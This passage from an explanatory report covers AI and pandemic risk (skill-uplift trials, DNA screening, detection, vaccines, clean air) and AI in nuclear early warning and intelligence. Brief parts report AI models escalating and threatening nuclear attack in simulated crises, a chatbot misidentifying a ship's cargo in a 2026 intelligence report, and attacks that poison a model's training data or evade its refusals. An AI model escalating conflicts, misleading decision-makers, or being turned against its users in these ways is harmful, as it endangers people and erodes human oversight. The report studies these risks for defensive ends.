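Some evidence already suggests that such a trial would change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's forecasts. In the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk, four months of discussion barely changed the estimates of either superforecasters or experts.

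The same forecasters said they would associate a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If fivefold uplift makes outbreaks caused by novices five times as likely and changes nothing else, the total doubles only when novices accounted for a quarter of the original likelihood. That would mean the forecasters attribute most of the original risk to other sources, such as laboratory accidents, experts and states.

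A trial like this can't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, and even a clear result would soon be out of date. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when AI companies had already released more capable models. Someone would have to repeat the trial with the same tasks every year or so to show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results is closing.

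## Whether pandemic defense would improve faster than the means of attack

AI could make it easier to start an epidemic and still reduce the danger if it improves defenses by more. Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent or survive the attack. For pandemics, the balance depends on much more than how good the models are at biology, because defenders also have to test, manufacture and distribute what they design.

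### When both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. AI can have the same effect as a larger budget for each side. For example, if it doubles the speed at which people find software flaws, hackers and security teams can both do what used to take twice the staff.

Equal increases in attack and defense often don't cancel out. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border, so an invader can go around it. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the invader has to break through it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of the gap.

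Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random with equal skill. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

Better search tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and show that it occurs whenever four conditions hold:

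- a fully defended point is safe from attack;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point;
- with less investment, the attacker is likely to find a badly defended point;
- the whole attack succeeds if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably does not follow the pattern. Interceptors sometimes miss, and if a ship fired enough of them to block every path, they would get in each other's way. The defender therefore never reaches full coverage, and more missiles on both sides simply favor the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

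### Whether biology fits the pattern

Defenders cannot counter every possible pathogen individually, because there are far too many and a vaccine usually works against only a few. If defense depends on doing so, more investment on both sides might favor attackers indefinitely, as with missiles. But people become infected by only a handful of routes, such as air, touch, water and insects, and defenders can protect a route without knowing which pathogen will use it. An air filter, for example, removes germs that nobody has identified.

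Contagion also gives defenders some room for error. One infection is not an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people block more than two thirds of those infections, so a defense can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. (This does not help against an agent that doesn't spread between people, since there is no chain of infection to break.)

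The model treats a conflict as a single round in which both sides use everything they have, but an epidemic keeps growing while the defenders prepare. A vaccine that works perfectly but arrives after a year is therefore a much weaker defense than the model would imply.

Death rates in war show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, and some people find this reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense. For example, nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but governments have avoided using them since 1945. The record is even less useful for judging pandemic defense, because hardly anyone has tried to cause a pandemic.

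### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening could stop an attack before anyone is infected.

AI helps both attackers and defenders in sequence screening. Protein-design software can produce sequences unlike those on the list. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a test in which screening tools missed some of these sequences until researchers updated the tools. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that updated tools performed well on AI-altered sequences but said that the field urgently needs additional approaches.

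One such approach is to put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that does this without harming the proteins' function. A DNA supplier could then recognize where a design came from, but only if the designer used software that adds the watermark. AI could also help analysts combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, each of which might see only one harmless-looking piece of a plot.

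AI cannot make suppliers screen, however. That takes law, and the law is patchy.

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

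The screening rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can save money by not screening. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Bills in both chambers would extend the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would cover every supplier selling to US customers. The industry mostly wants such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter whose signers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

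Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. In August 2026, ministers were considering whether to make screening compulsory, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Union has no common requirement yet, and national rules vary where they exist. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would control a list of sequences and technologies. EESC (2026), an opinion from an EU advisory committee, recommends also licensing recipients, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Health ministers held their first debate on the act on June 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

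American screening rules may matter abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to the United States. But screening would do little against a state program and nothing against a natural pandemic. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall calling screening only one tool among many. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help whatever the disease's origin.

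### Early detection

If cases double every five days, they double four times in 20 days, so a government that responds 20 days earlier faces one sixteenth as many cases. With 160 cases instead of 2,560, health workers may still be able to find and isolate nearly everyone who was exposed.

Ordinary tests look for a disease that a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* reports that bedside sequencing is spreading from a few National Health Service hospital groups towards thirty, and that it could identify a new pathogen in the first patients infected. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) also announced a new approach to biological surveillance.

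Testing sewage can reveal infections that hospitals miss, because sewage contains traces from nearly everyone in a city, including people with no symptoms or too mild an illness to seek care. But any one virus makes up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage. If a laboratory read a billion fragments of this material a week, and one in ten million came from a new virus when 1 percent of the city was infected, the laboratory would find about 100 fragments of the virus. If it needed 10 to raise an alarm, it could detect the virus when 0.1 percent of people were infected. Ten times as much sequencing would lower this to 0.01 percent, about 17 days earlier if cases double every five days.

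AI can help sort the billions of genetic fragments and judge whether an unfamiliar one comes from something dangerous. This may be essential, because people will soon ignore a system that raises a false alarm every week. But the time saved is modest if the analysis was already quick. Cutting it from two days to two hours would reduce the number of cases at the time of the response by a little over a fifth. Someone still has to collect the samples, carry them to a laboratory and run the sequencing machines.

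Officials also have to act on a warning. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many Western governments imposed their main restrictions only around the middle of March. If cases double every five days, a 45-day delay multiplies them by about 500, which far outweighs any plausible gain from faster analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges that the way the United States governs biosecurity leaves it unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threats.

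### Vaccines and drugs

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorized the vaccine about eleven months later, in December, so an AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

AI could save more time on diseases for which good vaccine designs are harder to find, and on drugs, which usually take much longer to design. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets. That is an important early step towards a drug, but a protein that binds to its target in a laboratory may still fail in patients. Better designs could also shorten the whole process if fewer candidates failed in trials and companies had to start again less often.

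Vaccine trials are hard to speed up. Pfizer's main COVID-19 trial had about 43,000 participants and counted 170 cases of the disease, and the company had to wait for those people to fall ill. AI can help choose trial sites where infections are rising and analyze the results as they come in, but it cannot make the immune system respond faster or make a side effect that takes two months to appear show up in a week.

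Building factories and distributing vaccines also take time. At the end of 2021, a year after COVID-19 vaccination began in rich countries, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI might have made the factories more efficient, but it could not by itself have built more of them or persuaded rich countries to share doses.

Much of this work could happen before an outbreak. Researchers could develop and test a prototype vaccine for each major family of viruses, which would then need only a small change to work against a new member. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. AI would make these prototypes cheaper to design, though somebody would still have to pay for trials of vaccines against diseases that may never appear.

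Even 100 days is a long time in an uncontrolled epidemic. The table shows how many cases an outbreak that starts with 100 would reach in that time if it kept growing at the same rate.

| Time for cases to double | Cases after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 5 days | About 105 million |
| 10 days | About 102,000 |
| 20 days | 3,200 |

A fast vaccine is therefore much more valuable if something else slows the epidemic while people wait for it.

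### Protective equipment and clean air

Good masks and clean indoor air can protect people from the first day of a pandemic. Engineers can clean air by bringing in more from outside, filtering it, or disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. All of these methods work against unknown airborne pathogens.

As an illustration, suppose each infected person would infect three others on average, and half of those infections happen in buildings that could have cleaner air. If clean air prevents 80 percent of the infections there, the average falls to 1.8. If masks then prevent half of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone, and people would have to keep wearing the masks for as long as the danger lasted.

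AI might help find better filter materials or work out where in a building to put the equipment, but lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle. If a reusable respirator costs $20, buying one for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost about $7 billion. Whether a government does this depends on its willingness to pay, not on advances in AI. Installing equipment in millions of schools, offices and hospitals would take years, so most of it would have to be in place before an attack.

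### Whether attackers keep the advantage

An attacker chooses when to strike and with what, and can look for a pathogen that has no vaccine. Defenders don't know what is coming and have to protect people everywhere, including in countries with few hospitals. Defenders may also be slow. A RAND report, as summarized by ScholarPeer, estimates that the hardest of its nine proposed defenses would take more than four years to build, and AI companies will have released many new models by then.

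Defenses that work against any pathogen remove much of an attacker's advantage in choosing which one to use. The attacker's options are also limited. Jetelina's Portside article points out that viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious, since a virus that quickly kills the people it infects has fewer chances to spread. Smallpox was an exception, killing around three in ten of the people it infected and still spreading across the world. But the tendency makes a very destructive pathogen harder to design than a harmless one.

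Defenders could also get the best AI first. Anthropic does not make its most capable model's protein design and other biological research abilities generally available. If companies give such abilities to vaccine researchers early, defenders gain a head start, though it may last only until someone releases a comparable open model. These restrictions can also slow down legitimate scientists whom the company has not yet approved. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, favors tiered access, in which approved researchers can use the most sensitive data.

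Strong defenses might discourage some attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a strategy for the United States around this idea, and RAND also treats preparedness as a form of deterrence. A government that expects its weapon to fail has little reason to use it and risk retaliation. The argument is weaker for a sect that wants to kill as many people as possible and does not mind failing. RAND's analysts think such groups are harder to deter than states but easier to stop by restricting information and materials.

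Defense seems likely to prevail over attack only if people build much of it in advance. Air filters and stockpiled masks are already in place when an outbreak begins, while a new vaccine is still months away. Filters and masks are therefore good candidates for the defensive technology that Buterin wants to speed up.

### Forecasts of an epidemic that people cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides the most direct estimates of how AI and safeguards together affect the risk. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

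| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

If these rates lasted 20 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 6 percent at the baseline rate and 26 percent at the highest. The superforecasters' answers were similar. If AI helped non-experts make a virus, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

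OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025, before the institute had published the study, though most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030. By the experts' own figures, the risk for 2028 should therefore be closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent.

There are reasons to doubt that it is quite so high. The experts may have assumed that a model this good at answering questions would also help greatly in the laboratory, but the 2025 trial with beginners, which included o3, found no clear benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its follow-up that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial's results. The trial also suggests that AI was far from enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. But the models it used are now old, and security specialists remain worried. *How AI makes biological research more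 dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70 percent thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or will raise it within two or three years.

The 0.4 percent figure depends on safeguards that mostly do not exist yet. AI companies would have to prevent users from getting around a model's refusals, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. The United States, Britain and the EU do not yet require every supplier to screen. The forecasters also considered a ban on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download.

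### Measuring which side is ahead

If AI doubles the number of capable attackers and nothing else changes, defenses must halve each attempt's chance of success to keep the risk the same. Governments could test the defenses regularly, just as repeated laboratory trials would test how much AI helps attackers.

Testers can measure how well DNA screening works by placing suspicious orders under realistic conditions and counting how many get through. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72 percent of the time.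 A buyer who knew which suppliers were careless would be caught less often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

Investigators can measure early detection by reconstructing when each natural outbreak began and counting the days until the first alarm, and then until the first serious response. Health agencies could measure vaccine speed by running a yearly drill with a mild virus and timing each stage from the publication of its genome to the delivery of a million doses. If AI cut the design stage from weeks to hours but the whole drill still took ten months, it would have done little for defense. Trials could give some schools and offices cleaner air and compare infections there with those in similar buildings. This would show how much protection cleaner air offers in ordinary use, where people open windows, switch off noisy machines and meet elsewhere.

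## AI in nuclear early warning and intelligence

A nuclear missile fired from another continent arrives in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time. A government that wants to launch its own missiles before incoming warheads destroy them therefore has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. AI could make warnings more reliable and give leaders more time to think, but it could also make errors that people are less likely to catch.

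### From sensor to decision

US satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Computers combine the data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it may be, senior commanders confer with the president, who can choose a prepared response, ask for more information or wait. Any launch order then goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

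AI could help at every step before the order, and each use has its own way of going wrong.

| Step | What AI could do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a launch against background heat and light | Mistake an unfamiliar natural event for a launch |
| Combining sources | Compare satellite, radar and intelligence data | Treat several reports of the same error as confirmation |
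| Assessment | Estimate the size and purpose of an attack | Misread a crisis unlike anything in its training data |
| Options | Find plans and compare their consequences | Draw attention away from choices it leaves out |

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, points out that computers already do most of the processing of American infrared and radar data. He therefore thinks the added risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with the risk in the existing system.

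*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. AI may therefore influence a nuclear decision through ordinary intelligence reports well before it has a large role in missile warning.

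### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

On June 3, 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, and the number kept changing without any pattern. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had again detected nothing. Engineers later traced the false alarm to a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

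The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because this time the error came from the satellite warning system itself. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the British institute Chatham House, recounts that the system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. He treated the alarm as false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight on clouds for missiles.

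AI would be well suited to catching errors like those of 1979 and 1980, because software can instantly compare a display with the raw sensor data. The 1983 error would have been harder to catch, because a model that had not been trained on that pattern of sunlight might have made the same mistake as the Soviet system. It could have classified the alarm as doubtful, as Petrov did, only if its developers had also trained it to recognize a plausible American attack.

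### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that each alarm lasts half an hour and that a real attack comes in one half-hour period per million, or about once every 57 years. If the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one period per 100,000, or about once every six years, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real attack it detects.

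Over a million periods, we would expect 0.99 alarms from real attacks and 10 false ones. About 91 percent of alarms would be false, even though the system is wrong in only about one period in 100,000.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million periods | Attacks detected per million periods | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
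| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9% |

If the system produced a tenth as many false alarms, about half of its alarms would still be false. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the original system caught 99.9 percent of attacks instead of 99 percent, about 91 percent of its alarms would still be false.

One attack every 57 years is a pessimistic assumption, because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack since governments built these systems. If attacks were ten times rarer, 91 percent of alarms would be false even for the system with one false alarm per million periods.

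Officers have good reason to take an alarm more seriously when war seems close, because an attack is more likely then. If the chance of an attack in a given half hour rose to 1 in 1,000, about 99 percent of the original system's alarms would be real. But nobody knows the true chance. A leader who puts it at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will be 99 percent sure that an alarm is real when the probability is only about 50 percent.

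### Better systems and greater trust

Fewer false alarms would also make people more inclined to believe the next one. In the example, the original system raises ten false alarms in 57 years. If people reject 99 percent of them, the expected number they believe over that time is 0.1. The improved system raises only one, but if its reliability leads people to reject false alarms only 90 percent of the time, the expected number is still 0.1. If they reject only 80 percent, the expected number is 0.2, which makes the improved system twice as dangerous as the original.

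Some extra trust in the improved system's alarms would be reasonable, because half of them would be real. But officers who have never seen a false alarm have no practice recognizing one. Militaries could partly make up for this by including false alarms in exercises.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton School research, published in January, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gave people false confidence. Neither result comes from trained officers handling missile warnings, who would presumably be more careful but would also have far less time.

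Combining several systems could reduce false alarms much further. Shaw and colleagues describe a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on whether an attack is under way. Suppose two systems each raise a false alarm in one period per 100,000, for entirely unrelated reasons. Both would raise one in the same period only once per 10 billion periods. If each system detects 99 percent of real attacks, requiring both to agree would lower the detection rate only to about 98 percent.

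The benefit of a second system shrinks quickly if both systems share weaknesses. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both, they will give false alarms together in about one period per 10 million, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. Models from different companies may still have learned from the same data. A satellite and a radar are more independent because they measure different things, which is why the United States looks for confirmation from both.

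### More time for leaders

Messmer thinks AI could lower the risk of war by determining faster than people can whether an attack is under way, which would give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning takes 8, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 10. The president then has 12 minutes to decide, or 16 if AI halves the assessment time.

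Faster assessment could be less beneficial when a missile arrives in 15 minutes. Without AI, assessment and launch would take 18 minutes, so the government could not launch its missiles in time and would have to rely on forces that survive the attack. With AI, they would take 14 minutes, leaving one minute for the decision. The government could then launch on warning, but the president would have almost no time to question the warning.

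Long also sees a benefit in combining sensor data with other knowledge, such as records of past launches and intelligence on a rival's readiness and patrols. If a warning system reported an attack while the rival's submarines were in port and its bombers were under repair, officers would have good reason to doubt it. Experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed also thought AI could help reveal a rival's intentions, for example by analyzing whom its leaders talk to. One said this had become very hard with Russia during the COVID-19 pandemic, when President Putin saw few people.

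Speed may have the opposite effect in a slower crisis, when no missile is in the air, because leaders may use the time saved on analysis to decide sooner. Participants in a February 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable worried about losing "decision latency", the delay between an event and the response to it. One panelist argued that such delays can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy aims at faster decisions, and a government that expects its rival to decide quickly will feel pressure to do the same.

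Leaders are also more likely to use extra minutes to think if their missiles would survive an attack. A government with missiles safe on submarines can wait to see whether nuclear weapons explode, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground is under pressure to act on the warning alone, however good its AI is.

### Scarce data and deliberate deception

AI models learn best from many examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to use synthetic data, such as records of simulated attacks. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed stressed that developers would have to create and check this data carefully. A model trained on simulated attacks may learn the simulation's assumptions. If the simulation includes only massive attacks, for example, the model may misjudge a small one.

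Messmer adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data. During a crisis, a rival may move its launchers, silence its radios and send its submarines to sea because it fears an attack. A model trained mostly on peacetime data could mistake these precautions for preparations for a first strike. The model may also be hard to correct, because researchers often cannot explain how a neural network reached its answer. An officer who receives only a probability from a model has much less to question than Petrov did, since he knew why the Soviet system deserved suspicion.

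Long's assessment of the risk is most convincing for detecting missile launches, because the United States has recorded many test launches and the physics does not change in a crisis. It is less convincing for judging what a rival intends, because there are few past cases and each depended on particular leaders and circumstances.

A rival can also plant misleading evidence. Shaw and colleagues describe possible attacks on a leader's sources of information, including adding false data to a model's training material and faking audio or video of trusted people. These could make a leader believe in an attack that isn't happening or doubt a real one. One of their interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". The RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to make it easier to insert false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it.

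Alignment offers only limited protection against false sensor signals, because a system that faithfully reports its sensor data will pass them on. Using several kinds of sensor helps more, since an enemy then has to feed consistent false signals to all of them. But if each country thinks a rival could deceive its warning system, officials may also distrust a reassuring result and keep more weapons ready to fire.

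### The Chinese ship

A 2026 case shows how an AI error can pass through ordinary intelligence work. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed it in September in a CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and military aircraft already in the air.

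*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI put the answer in the military's usual reporting format, which apparently made it look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

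Officials caught the mistake just before the planned operation. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They then called off the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China could have answered a boarding with a protest, but a boarding could also have led to fighting between two nuclear powers.

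People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The 2026 case is therefore weak evidence that AI makes analysts less accurate. It more strongly suggests that an analyst with a chatbot can finish a report on a serious accusation with little help from colleagues who might have questioned it.

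The number of AI-assisted intelligence reports also matters. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites a Pentagon memo about giving leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian personnel. If one in a thousand of them wrote an AI-assisted intelligence report each week, and one report in 10,000 contained a false claim serious enough to prompt military action, the Pentagon would have to catch such a claim about every three weeks.

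### Would alignment have prevented it?

The analyst wanted to know what the ship was carrying, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot resisted its user or pursued a goal of its own, so alignment in the sense of obedience would probably not have prevented the mistake.

A model aligned in a broader sense would have helped more. Analysts presumably want a model to tell them how sure it is and which evidence supports its answer. A model that reliably did so might have written that the manifest was ambiguous and that no other source confirmed the guess. But the analyst could still have left that warning out of the report, and a model that is confidently wrong cannot give a useful warning.

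More capable models would make fewer such mistakes, although, as with missile warning, people might then check their output less. Better procedures would be a more dependable remedy. According to Schuler, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI. A rule could require every report to state which conclusions came from a model, and a second analyst to check the original evidence before anyone acts on the report. In this case, a late check by people was enough to stop the operation.

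In another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments of the nuclear age arose largely from misperception, poor communication and how organizations worked. Panda concludes that safety in such settings depends on the culture of the organizations that use AI as well as on alignment.

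### Commitments to human control

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step, and Messmer suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state.

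None of these commitments is a binding treaty. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control, but its resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one. Congress included a related principle in the defense authorization act it passed in December 2024, which declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

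Support for keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions is broad. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. A government that trusts its commanders gives up little by promising to keep humans in control. Long notes that a leader who fears a disarming attack, and who trusts neither the generals nor any successor, has more reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" launch system under such conditions.

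A promise of human control is also much less precise than it sounds. Long describes a series of changes to the binder of reference material that an American president would consult in a nuclear crisis:

- staff put the same pages on a tablet;
- the tablet links to other databases;
- it offers information that the president seems to want but has not asked for;
- it recommends courses of action, with the advantages and disadvantages of each.

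A rule that a person must authorize any launch permits every version, because the president always makes the final decision. But in the last version, AI has chosen much of what the president sees. Shaw and colleagues report a related fear that polished briefings from a language model would lead a president to assume that experienced staff had already checked them.

The American, British and French commitments cover launch authority and also actions "critical to informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. But they don't define which actions are critical or how much a person must do. It's unclear, for example, whether an officer must examine the raw data before approving a model's assessment or can just glance at a screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that human control may mean little if AI speeds up events so much that people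 have to rely on AI to keep up.

A commitment to keep a person in the loop would be more useful if it specified at least how long that person has to decide, whether they can see evidence the model has not processed, and whether they can be punished for rejecting its advice. Petrov had an independent reason to doubt the alarm, and he officially received a reprimand for not following protocol. If a military punishes such decisions, the person in the loop may be afraid to disagree with the model.

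Even a precise commitment would be hard for rivals to verify, because no government will let another inspect the software in its command system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also cautions that the focus on launch decisions distracts from AI in the sensors and intelligence systems that shape leaders' understanding of a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching weapons, fed by a widely reported study of simulated crises, draws attention away from more realistic threats.

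### Fail-safe reviews

Each country can look for these weaknesses in its own systems, without waiting for an agreement, by conducting a nuclear fail-safe review. This is a comprehensive examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems to reduce the danger of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that US law required an independent review of this kind, which concluded in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have since held workshops on such reviews with experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

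The 2024 review predates much of the military's current use of AI, so Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a new generation of reviews. She argues that earlier ones could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Those assumptions are less safe for a model whose answers may change after an update or with a small change in a prompt's wording. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) also argues for repeating the reviews regularly.

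A review could test the warning system and its users together. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable favored this approach, since a good model can still lead to bad decisions if its users trust it too much. Reviewers could replay the data from the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, plant a false AI-assisted report during an exercise, and count how many officers notice that it is false. They could also check for "function creep", in which a tool approved for sorting images comes to be used for advice on targets without any new tests.

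A government that reviews itself may overlook embarrassing problems, and it will keep most of the results secret, so its rivals gain little reassurance. But each nuclear power benefits from the others' reviews even if it never sees the results, because it could be the target of a launch caused by another country's false alarm.

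## How AI models advise in simulated nuclear crises

Militaries have begun using language models to draft and compare options. Researchers have studied how models advise in a crisis by letting them lead imaginary countries or asking them what a real country should do. The models threaten nuclear attack fairly often, but how often they go beyond threats depends heavily on the rules of the test.

In 2024, researchers began testing AI models in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control a group of countries during a simulated two-week crisis, and all five tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

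### A tournament between three models

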